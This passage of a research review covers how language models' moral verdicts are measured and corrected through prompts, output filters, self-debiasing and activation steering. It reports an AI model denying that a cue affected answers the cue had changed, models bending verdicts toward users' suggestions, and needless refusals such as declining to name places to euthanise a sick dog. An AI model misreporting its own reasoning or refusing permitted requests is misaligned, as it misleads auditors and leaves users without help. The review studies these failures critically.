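The choice of dilemmas also affects the result. Huang modelled the two shares as

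$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance according to its numerical ratings, $m$ is its susceptibility to the wording, and $s$ describes how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. The function $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.3$, an undecided model ($\theta = 0$) has a pull of 0.32. If the same model has a firm stance ($\theta = 0.9$), the pull is only 0.06, because it gives nearly the same verdict under either wording.

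A test made up of clear cases will underestimate the bias that appears in hard ones, which can make a susceptible model look robust. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no bias on average, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. According to the fitted model, its firm views hid two opposing preferences. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern without using the models' own ratings. Models answered "no" twice more often when the five moral theories disagreed more about a scenario, but choosing the longest scenarios had no reliable effect.

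### Cues in opposite directions

A model can also look neutral until something in the prompt pushes it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asks models from five families which of two groups to save from death, such as young or old people. It asks first without a cue, then with a cue favouring group A, and then with the same cue reversed to favour group B. Most cues are single sentences, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save one of the groups. The paper repeats the test on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts between values.

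On average, a cue shifted the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Asking again without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. To find out whether a model yields more easily in one direction, the team compared the changes in the logarithm of the odds:

$$s(d) = \log \text{odds}(d \mid \text{cue for } d) - \log \text{odds}(d \mid \text{no cue}), \qquad \text{asymmetry} = s(B) - s(A).$$

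Suppose a model initially chooses groups A and B half the time each. A cue for A raises A's share to 80%, and the same cue for B raises B's share to 60%. Then $s(A) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, $s(B) = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and the asymmetry is -0.98. The model looks impartial without a cue but is much easier to push towards A.

Such hidden leans were common. Among the combinations of model, groups and cue that looked neutral at first, 44% in the rescue task and 39% on BBQ showed a significant asymmetry. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 43% and 29%. The rate on DailyDilemmas was only 9% before the correction, but the options there represent different values, so there is less reason to expect an even split.

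These results concern wording in a slightly different sense from Huang's. Questions that use "approve" and "oppose" should get opposite answers, whereas a user's preference adds information that a model might reasonably consider. A shift in the answer is therefore not necessarily a fault, and an asymmetry between directions can even be welcome. On BBQ, for example, models associated bad traits with poor people but were easier to push away from this stereotype than further towards it.

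Cues had the opposite of their intended effect in 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue task and 10.5% on BBQ, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these. In the rescue task, where a model already had a clear preference, cues against the preference backfired in 26% of significant cases and cues in favour of it in 13%, so a sentence meant to counter a bias may strengthen it.

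Asking the model about the cue is an unreliable check. After trials with a backfiring cue, GPT-5.2 usually identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference (75% on BBQ and 83% in the rescue task). Some denials may be accurate, since a cue that shifts the overall rate doesn't change every answer. But they cannot all be accurate, and an auditor who relied on them would miss the effect.

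### What to measure before correcting a model

Before correcting a bias, it is most useful to compare the model's forced answers with its free-text answers. If the bias appears only in yes/no answers, changing the answer format may be enough for the application, and changing the weights could damage judgements that were never biased. If it also appears in free text, the forced questions should cover both directions, both orders and neutral labels, and preferably reverse the question in more than one way. Luna's results show that a single pair of verbs can give a misleading answer. Tests for omission bias also have to vary the default.

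Testers need to ask the same full set of questions after the correction, because a change may not show up in a single score. As Huang increased Luna's reasoning effort, its apparent bias stayed between -0.07 and -0.09, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Someone who tracked only the apparent bias would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. Turning reasoning on shrank Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias by 0.70, so the reasoning setting has to stay the same before and after a correction. If the correction will be an instruction in the prompt, testing cues in both directions can show whether it is likely to backfire.

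An auditor also has to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after about four weeks, but Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. Repeating each question many times reduces this noise, but it does not compensate for having few dilemmas. Huang's study collected 1.35 million answers but supports conclusions about at most 18 cases per comparison, and a correction tested on those cases would still need testing on new ones.

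## Can prompts and output filters correct a moral bias?

The easiest corrections don't change a model's weights or activations. A developer can screen the words the model is about to produce, or tell the model in the prompt what to avoid. Both methods can change a model's output a great deal, but most of the evidence concerns insults and stereotypes rather than moral verdicts.

### Filtering words by moral score

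Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction to screen the output of another model, OpenAI's GPT-2. The filter adds a check before GPT-2 writes each token:

1. GPT-2 computes a probability for every possible next token, and the usual sampling rules keep only the most probable candidates.
2. The program adds each candidate to the text so far and uses BERT to compute a moral score for the whole extended text.
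3. It drops every candidate whose extended text scores below a fixed threshold $t$.
4. If fewer than five candidates would remain, it keeps the five with the highest scores.
5. GPT-2 draws the next token from those that are left, and the process starts again.

Scoring the whole text allows the filter to treat "killing time" differently from "killing people", which a list of banned words cannot do.

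The team tested the filter on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings, and had GPT-2 complete each one ten times. An automated tool, Perspective API, estimated how likely each text was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The table gives the probability that at least one of several texts was toxic.

| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
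|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, published baseline | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, the team's settings, no filter | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Filter, $t = -0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Filter, $t = 0$ | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Filter, $t = 0.5$ | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| List of banned words | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Further training on non-toxic text (DAPT) | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Activation changes guided by a classifier (PPLM) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

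The two baselines differ because the filter removes candidates, so the team let GPT-2 consider more of them. With these settings and no filter, GPT-2's toxicity on toxic openings was already 0.71 rather than 0.87. Adding the filter with $t = 0$ cut it to 0.31, a reduction of 56%. Measuring from 0.71 narrows the filter's lead over the other methods, whose results come from the published settings. PPLM's drop of 0.38, from 0.87 to 0.49, is nearly as large as the filter's drop of 0.40, although the PPLM figures cover only 10,000 of the openings.

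Filtering out toxicity can also make the text worse. Given the opening "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an", GPT-2 filtered with $t = 0.5$ continued with "angel in my life", which is harmless but doesn't fit the opening well. The main results cover only toxicity, so they don't show how often this happens.

Making text less toxic is also different from correcting a moral judgement. A polite sentence that recommends fraud can be less toxic than a rude one that condemns it. A model can approve or disapprove of assisted suicide without using an offensive word, and both answers would score equally well on the toxicity test. The filter doesn't change GPT-2 itself, so any norms the model has remain when somebody switches the filter off.

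The filter applies BERT's norms to GPT-2's output. "Eating meat" scores below even the most lenient threshold, so the filter may push GPT-2 away from a practice that most of the online participants accepted. With $t = 0.5$, "having fun" (0.3) and "having savings" (0.2) also score below the threshold, although the students and the online participants approved of both almost unanimously. Because moral scores of this kind handle negation badly, the filter may also be about as likely to block a condemnation of cruelty as praise of it. Schramowski and colleagues see the filter's independence from GPT-2's own biases as an advantage, but they acknowledge that BERT has biases too, and they warn against using such models for actual moral advice.

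### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, managed without a second model. They ran the same model twice, once on the text $x$ and once on $x$ with an introduction $y$ such as "The following text contains a threat". If a word $w$ became more probable after the introduction, they reduced its probability in the real output:

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w \mid x)\, e^{\lambda \min(0,\, \Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid y, x).$$

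A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. On 1,225 especially difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the largest GPT-2 model produced each of six kinds of bad content, such as threats and profanity, in 39.4% of cases on average. With $\lambda = 100$ this fell to 17.6%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Human raters who read a sample also found about half as much bad content as before and did not find the text less fluent.

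Schick and colleagues asked for a threat in order to avoid one because the models of the time handled negation poorly, and because an introduction such as "The following text is not racist" makes even a human reader expect something close to racism. Qureshi, Es-Sebbani and colleagues (2024), in *REFINE-LM*, later trained a small extra layer to adjust the output probabilities, with a reward for treating the members of two groups alike. By then, larger models had made it practical to ask directly for text without the bias.

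### Asking a model to correct itself

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all of which Anthropic had tuned on human ratings. The first experiment used BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab with an app, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is that one can't tell.

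The team asked each question in three ways: on its own, with the sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and with that sentence plus a step in which the model first wrote out how to avoid bias. Compared with the question alone, the instruction reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and the instruction with written reasoning reduced it by about 84%. Accuracy stayed high on the versions of the questions where the text contains the answer, so the model did not achieve this by never committing to an answer.

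The second experiment measured whether a model used "she" more often for occupations with more women. Without an instruction, the correlation between its use of "she" and the share of women in American employment statistics was about 0.6. In the largest model, the correlation fell to about 0 when the team asked the model to avoid stereotypes and reason first, and rose to nearly 1 when the prompt gave the real percentages as a target. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better.

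In the third experiment, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class, and the descriptions differ only in the student's race. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. With an instruction to ignore race and a reasoning step, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. The result also depended on how long the developers had tuned the model. With the instruction alone, the gap was 15 points against Black students after 50 steps of tuning, about zero after 600, and 10 points in their favour after 1,000. The same instruction can therefore correct too little, about enough or too much, and developers have to measure the gap to know which.

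Ganguli and colleagues found that self-correction appeared at 22 billion parameters, but later work doesn't support a fixed threshold. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports success with a 3.8-billion-parameter model. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2025), Liu, Qi and colleagues obtained large improvements from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On BBQ's questions about age, Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after repeated instructions, and 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

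Despite these gains, Liu and colleagues argue that the ability is superficial. They reasoned that a model which really corrected itself should be able to recognise what was wrong, and they tested this in two ways:

- They asked Mistral which social group a BBQ text stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias examined, it did worse with the self-correction dialogue in its context than without it.
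- They showed it two of its own replies from the same dialogue and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than self-correction had actually made its replies less toxic.

A stronger model also gave Mistral comments on its answers. These comments alone raised the age score to 98.8%. But when Mistral had both the comments and its own written reasoning, its answers depended more on the reasoning, even though the activations for the comments were more similar to those for a correct justification.

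These tests show that avoiding a stereotype and identifying one are different skills, which is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. To answer that it can't tell who was uncomfortable with the phone, a model only has to detect that the text doesn't include this information, and it doesn't need to have learned anything about old people and technology. The experiments also don't compare base models with tuned ones, so they are poor evidence about what is innate, if "innate" means learned from pretraining alone.

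Liu and colleagues also used only the BBQ questions whose correct answer is that one can't tell, so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks of this kind often lead models to give evasive answers regardless of the question. Llama 2 7B Chat identified biased content well, but it also labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. Some of the apparent correction in smaller models may therefore be general caution, an explanation that Ganguli and colleagues ruled out for their own models.

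Ganguli's and Liu's claims are mostly compatible, since Ganguli's is about what models write when asked and Liu's is about how they arrive at it. How they arrive at it matters in practice because a shallow correction is less likely to carry over to new tasks. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) supports this concern. It found that the biases of prompted models correlated moderately to strongly with those of the underlying pretrained models, and that none of the debiasing prompts tested reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and social groups. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) also reports that instructions improved models' answers without a clear improvement in their activations.

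### How long does an instruction last?

All of these experiments used short exchanges about a single question or text. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of ten turns. The system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, told the model to favour one of two opposing values, which were either self-direction and security or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. A second model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one. The team regards both values in each pair as legitimate, so the experiment tests whether a model keeps to a chosen standard, not whether that standard is right.

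To follow the conversation, they trained a linear probe to score each value from the activations and computed

$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b},$$

where $z_t^{a}$ and $z_t^{b}$ are the standardised scores of the two values after turn $t$. Without instructions, the three models tested mostly leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the developer and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that agreed with the model's original lean won on average in 39 of 48 comparisons, whichever of the two it was. Half of these comparisons used prompts and half used edits to the activations, and the exceptions were spread across the methods.

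Some instructions quickly lost their effect, which the averages don't show. The team told Qwen3 14B to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. Its score was 2.10 after the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama 3.1 8B's score stayed steady in the same test. But when the instruction and the user both favoured power, against the model's tendency, Llama moved towards power for three or four turns and favoured universalism again by the seventh. The replies stayed fluent throughout, so a developer who checked only their quality would have missed the change.

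The instruction doesn't explain all of Qwen's decline. Its score also fell by 0.87 in conversations where neither side pushed for a value, apparently because the scripted first message drew an unusually strong response. The probe is also a weak point, because the team trained it on separate short texts, where it was moderately accurate, and didn't check its scores against human readings of the conversations.

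An instruction's effect can also weaken when nobody argues against it. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B once, at the start, to either strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions in a row. Across 50 repetitions, the answers drifted towards neutral under both instructions, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject benevolence.

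*Drift No More?* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments on instructions and goals in general, models drifted from the user's request only up to a certain level, and reminders lowered that level. Liscio and colleagues tried reminders for values by having another model read each reply and insert a correction when the reply strayed. This kept Llama 3.1 8B favoring power for all ten turns, but it worked no better than the original prompt in the conversations about self-direction and security. Repeating a moral instruction is easy and sometimes helps, but a developer has to test it over whole conversations and for each value separately.

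### When the user suggests the verdict

Users often reveal which verdict they expect, and this can pull against a developer's instruction. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, took 500 posts from the Reddit forum about everyday conflicts and added a sentence suggesting that the writer was, or was not, to blame. The sentence expressed more or less certainty but gave no new facts. They then computed

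$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{blame} \mid \text{user suggests blame})}{P(\text{blame} \mid \text{user suggests no blame})},$$

with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. A score of zero means that the suggestion made no difference. All six models had positive scores on these posts. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which means that it blamed the writer about 3.3 times as often when the user suggested blame. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the steadiest at 0.13, or about 1.35 times as often.

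*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that models yield more readily to good suggestions than to bad ones on factual questions, but follow pressure in either direction on moral questions. A user can therefore talk a model into a biased verdict as well as out of one.

Bhalla and Gligorić tried telling models to ignore the user's opinion on contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites, using an instruction that included "Do not be sycophantic". The instruction partially helped some models but made others, including Llama 4 Scout, more compliant. It helped least when the user sounded most certain. Blandfort and colleagues found a similar reversal in moral choices, where a cue against a model's preference sometimes strengthened that preference.

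A longer prompt worked much better. It contained ten worked examples in which the model identifies the user's suggestion, considers how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, answers again while ignoring the suggestion, and then decides. For users who sounded certain, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 (a 25-fold difference) to 0.02. A model that always said "no" would also score zero, but Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to genuine evidence. The prompt overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users. With users who sounded certain, it said "yes" less than half as often when they suggested "yes" as when they suggested "no". The debate questions include ethical topics, but the team didn't test the longer prompt on the Reddit posts, so its effect on verdicts about personal conduct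 is unknown.

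## What happens when a moral direction is added or removed inside the model?

Prompts change a model's activations indirectly, through the text the model reads. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also change them directly. The two basic edits both use a direction $v$ of length 1. Addition moves an activation $h$ a chosen distance $\alpha$ along $v$, and projection removal is the subtraction already shown for BERT's embeddings:

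$$\text{addition: } h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \text{removal: } h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic short. Let the activation be $h = (2, 1)$ and the moral direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Removal subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $v$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ with $\alpha = -1$ gives $(1.4, 0.2)$, whose component is $0.84 + 0.16 = 1$, half the original.

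With $\alpha = -2$, addition would change this activation in the same way as removal. The two operations differ for other activations, such as $(1, -2)$, which has a component of $-1$ along the direction.

| | Component of $(2, 1)$ | Component of $(1, -2)$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2 | -1 | 3 |
| Addition, $\alpha = -1$ | 1 | -2 | 3 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that $v$ runs from disapproval to approval and the two activations belong to different actions. Addition lowers both activations along $v$ by the same amount, which preserves the gap between them, while removal erases the gap. A developer who finds a model too lenient overall would therefore choose addition, and one who wants a consideration to stop affecting the model's judgments would choose removal.

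Removing a direction sets an activation's component along it to zero, which may not be neutral. If ordinary sentences have components of around 5, a component of 0 is extreme for the later layers. Setting the component to its average instead avoids this. All four steering studies below use addition.

### Choosing the layer, the strength and the examples

An edit in an early layer acts on little more than the words, and an edit in a late layer leaves few layers to process the change. Hu and colleagues edited layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B because their probe was most accurate there. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used layer 15 in every model, although their models have between 28 and 42 layers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one where the edit changed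 the answers most. Testing the edit itself is the most direct method, because a probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the layer influences the verdict.

The same $\alpha$ can be a nudge in one model and a violent shove in another, because typical activations differ in length by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the average length $\bar{r}_\ell$ of each layer's activations on 10,000 web documents and set the strength as a fraction of it:

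$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\bar{r}_\ell}.$$

The activation $(2, 1)$ has a length of about 2.24. If that were the average activation length, the edit with $\alpha = -1$ would have $\rho \approx -0.45$, more than twice the largest strength in Yu's main experiments (0.20).

The contrast examples determine what the vector contains. If there are only a few, the vector also includes accidental differences in topic, length or tone. Yu and colleagues averaged over 200 vignettes on each side, while Andersen and Dichas used a single pair of sentences for each vector.

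### Steering five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues added each foundation's vector at seven strengths, from $\rho = -0.20$ to $0.20$, and gave the model the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The model did not write any answers. The team took the probabilities $p_k$ of the five possible ratings and computed the average rating,

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k,$$

then fitted a straight line to the change in $S$. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the score rose with $\rho$ and the line explained at least 90% of the variation. The two exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B.

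The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any smooth response looks like a straight line over a short enough range and because, as in the test on Reddit posts, a vector needed to work in only one of dozens of layers. The slopes are more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.41 in the base model and 1.42 in the instruction-tuned one, which means changes of 0.08 and 0.28 points on a five-point scale at the largest strength. For Mistral 7B, the corresponding slopes were 0.13 and 2.62, or changes of 0.03 and 0.52 points.

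Fine-tuning made Llama 8B and Mistral easier to steer. It made all four Qwen models harder to steer, with the base versions responding about two to four times as strongly as the tuned ones. A steering strength that works on a base model may therefore do very little to the chat model built from it. The effects on steering roughly match how fine-tuning changed the separation between moral and non-moral posts in the same models. Nobody has shown which part of the developers' training is responsible.

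The foundations also differed. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, care responded most, and authority responded less than a fifth as strongly.

The team then replaced each dense vector with a sum of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to it in direction. In 17 of 20 cases across four models, this moved the score at least as much as the dense vector did. It even worked for authority and loyalty in the tuned Llama 8B, where the dense vectors had little effect. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features are "functional causal handles" on moral behaviour.

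The features may be useful for changing the model's moral scores, but the result doesn't confirm what they represent. The reviewers who checked the features' descriptions had confirmed none for loyalty, yet the loyalty features still changed the loyalty score. In the tuned Llama 8B, the features at their largest strength also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the dense vector. Some of the features' extra effect could come from disturbing the model more strongly.

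### Does the effect reach beyond the questionnaire?

These experiments scored each vector only on its own foundation. A vector that made the model rate every statement higher would also pass, so the scores alone don't establish that the care vector is specific to care.

Yu and colleagues deal with this better in a further experiment. They built a vector that runs from authority to care and gave the models a different questionnaire, Shalom Schwartz's inventory of personal values. According to psychological research, a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The scoring subtracts each model's average rating, so a model can't produce this pattern by agreeing with everything. Including two summary scores, 64 of 84 changes (76%) went in the predicted direction.

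These results support a connection between the vector and general values, but less strongly than 84 independent tests would. The summary scores overlap with the others. Self-transcendence, for example, is the average of universalism and benevolence. A change in the right direction also counted as correct however small it was, and one of the correct slopes was 0.001. The base version of Mistral 7B moved the wrong way on all six scores.

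The effect mostly didn't carry over to politics. Yu and colleagues asked the models to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, and expected the push towards care to make them more liberal. Only 4 of the 14 models moved that way, fewer than the 7 expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to the noise in a single question and to tuning that discourages chat models from stating political views. The second explanation can't account for the two base Llama models, which had no such tuning and became slightly more conservative.

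The models kept most of their general ability at small steering strengths. Up to $\rho = 0.20$, none of the 11 models tested with dense vectors lost more than 2.25 points on MMLU. At $\rho = 0.40$, the base Qwen2.5 7B lost up to 5.2 points and the base Mistral 7B up to 4.65, while most of the tuned models hardly changed. One of the 11 results, for the tuned Qwen3 30B, is uninformative because the model scored 26% before any steering, and guessing gives 25%. Its base version scored 76%, so reading the answer from the next token's probabilities apparently doesn't work for the tuned model. This might also explain why it produced both of the failed steering cases.

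### Steering only when a probe detects a need

Hu and colleagues first tried fixed vectors, which change every answer, including those that need no correction. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue short openings, such as one in which an elderly woman drops her groceries, and GPT-5 classified each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the share classified as virtuous. The team multiplied the difference between the average activations for virtue and vice by the strength $\lambda$, without first scaling that difference to length 1.

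| Foundation | $\lambda = -2$ | No steering | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |

The paper's text gives a figure above 85% "across foundations", but the results for fairness and loyalty contradict this. Loyalty peaked at 69% with $\lambda = 1$ and then fell, mostly because more continuations became neutral. The vectors are also quite effective in reverse, so people can use them to make a model crueller as well as kinder.

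Foundations can also conflict. Hu and colleagues give the example of a son who kills the scammer who robbed his mother. A vector that strengthens loyalty might make the model more accepting of the killing, while a care vector should do the opposite. Their solution, Adaptive Moral Fusion, sets the strength of each vector separately for each input:

1. The ten-class probe reads the activation and gives a probability $P_f$ for the vice opposed to each foundation $f$.
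2. Each foundation gets a weight, which is zero unless that probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\alpha_f = \lambda_{\text{base}} \max(0,\; P_f - \tau).$$

3. The program adds the weighted sum of the five vectors to the activation:

$$h' = h + \sum_f \alpha_f V_f.$$

The team set $\tau = 0.2$. If the probe gives 0.5 for cruelty, 0.3 for subversion and less than 0.2 for the other vices, the care vector gets a weight of $0.3\,\lambda_{\text{base}}$, the authority vector gets $0.1\,\lambda_{\text{base}}$ and the other vectors get zero.

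Hu and colleagues tested the method on two safety benchmarks. With steering, 19.66% of the harmful requests in HarmBench succeeded, and the model wrongly refused 2.00% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. Both rates were lower than for the unmodified model and for the fixed vectors. In one example, the unmodified model wrote an advertisement for a cleaning product made from bleach and vinegar, while the steered model warned that the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. The unmodified model also refused to tell a user where to have a sick dog put down, while the steered model listed several places.

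The dog example doesn't fit the idea of steering only when something is wrong. If no probability exceeds the threshold, the method doesn't change the activation, so the answer shouldn't change either. The probe must therefore have detected a vice in a harmless question, and steering towards virtue happened to make the answer more helpful. The same reasoning applies to every other question the model stopped refusing, so although needless refusals did fall, this can't be because the method left harmless questions alone.

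The threshold of 0.2 also favours the method, because both error rates were lowest at that value when Hu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.4 on these same benchmarks. The results on new prompts may be worse. They tested the method only on Llama 3.1 8B.

The norms a probe has learned matter more for correcting a moral bias than for making a model refuse dangerous requests. For instance, a probe that has learned from the Chinese dictionary to classify demonstrations as a vice against authority could steer the model towards obedience when it answers a question about a protest.

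### A persona and a vector on the same questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas compared steering with the simpler method of describing a person in the prompt. They gave six open-weight models the Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which 1,282 Norwegians had answered, and measured how far each model's five scores $x$ were from the Norwegian averages $\mu$:

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

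The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the Norwegians' scores vary together, so differences that are common among Norwegians count for less. Only three of the models passed the questionnaire's attention check as reliably as people do.

The persona was a few sentences about a Norwegian adult who grew up in a Nordic welfare society and joined a survey panel. It contained no scores, but it brought all three models much closer to the Norwegian averages.

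| Model | $d^2$ without persona | $d^2$ with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |

The first two rows average results from the normal and reversed orders of the answer scale. Qwen3 8B failed the attention check in the reversed order, so its row uses only the normal order.

Andersen and Dichas call this persona neutral, but it describes a person with a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Gemma's largest errors were scoring care and fairness about 6 points above the Norwegian averages, and a hint to be moderate could lower those scores. Testing a persona that keeps the hint but omits Norway would show how much each contributes.

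The vectors did much worse. Under the loyalty vector, Qwen3 8B and 14B gave all five foundations almost the same score. A vector meant to favour care and fairness raised the 14B model's $d^2$ from 9.0 to 31.5 (in the normal order), and one meant to favour the other three foundations raised it to 38.4. Personas written for the same purposes had moved the scores in the intended directions in all three models.

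This was a weak test of steering, as Andersen and Dichas partly acknowledge. Each vector came from one pair of sentences, and they tried only one layer. They chose the strength on a Norwegian model that failed the attention check, then applied it to every model without adjusting for the length of that model's activations. Yu's results suggest that a more careful procedure avoids the collapse. For a developer with only an afternoon, though, the persona is clearly the better choice.

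### Can steering reduce omission bias?

Omission bias would be a natural target for this kind of edit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, come closest to testing this. Their list of cognitive biases includes omission bias, in a family of judgement biases along with anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and the sunk cost fallacy. They subtracted a direction for each family from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B:

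$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

The bias scores fell by 26% to 32%, and by 27.9% on average for the judgement family. But the team reports its steering results by family, so they don't show how omission bias itself changed. The direction also isn't well suited to omission bias. The team computed it by comparing prompts that encourage the model to rely on earlier, similar cases with prompts that discourage this, and neither kind mentions the difference between acting and failing to act.

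Random directions, used as controls, also reduced the bias scores, and the learned ones did better by only 1.6%. A direction computed for one family worked about as well on the others, with an average change of -0.13 compared with -0.14 for the matching family. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. That is plausible for a bias such as always choosing the first option, because almost anything that makes the choice less regular will lower the score. The team also searched 31 strengths at three layers in each model, with only 100 examples per family, so the best settings could easily have scored well by chance.

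Subtracting the judgement direction lowered Qwen's scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19.0 percentage points, and Llama's by less than one. For Qwen, this looks more like damage than correction. Any claim to have steered a moral bias should include a control with a random direction of the same strength, which is easy to run.

### Questionnaire scores and real dilemmas

Suppose that steering raises a model's care score by 0.28 points, the average effect in the tuned Llama 8B. Before steering, the model might assign 80% probability to a rating of 4 and 20% to a rating of 5, for an average of 4.20. Afterwards, the probabilities might be 52% and 48%, for an average of 4.48. The most likely answer is 4 both times, so a user who saw only that answer would notice no change.

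Even a larger shift in questionnaire ratings would not show whether the model weighs one concern against another differently, because each question covers only one concern. A model can rate both compassion and obedience more highly and still make the same choices when they conflict. Because Yu's care vector contrasts cruelty with breaches of convention, adding it may make harm more prominent in the model's computation without changing which of two harms the model would accept.

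Summary scores can improve even when the intended change hasn't happened. Andersen and Dichas applied their loyalty vector with $\alpha = -5$ to push Gemma away from loyalty. All figures here use the normal order of the answer scale, and each foundation's score ranges from 6 to 36.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
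| Pushed towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Pushed away from loyalty | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Pushing the model away from loyalty raised its loyalty score by a point and moved authority and sanctity further from the Norwegian averages. But care and fairness fell by about 5 points each, which cut $d^2$ by almost two thirds. The edit mostly flattened the profile, which happened to bring it closer to the Norwegian one, so by distance alone it would be one of the most successful corrections in the study.

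The questionnaire also may not measure a stable property of a model. When the answer scale was reversed, Qwen3 8B had about a 30% chance of passing the attention check without the persona and about a 98% chance with it. Andersen and Dichas connect this result to a warning by Sanne Peereboom and colleagues about "cognitive phantoms", traits that a model appears to have when it answers a questionnaire designed for humans but may not actually have. If a persona can change whether a model responds to the content of the questions, a vector might too, and the score would then change for reasons unrelated to morality.

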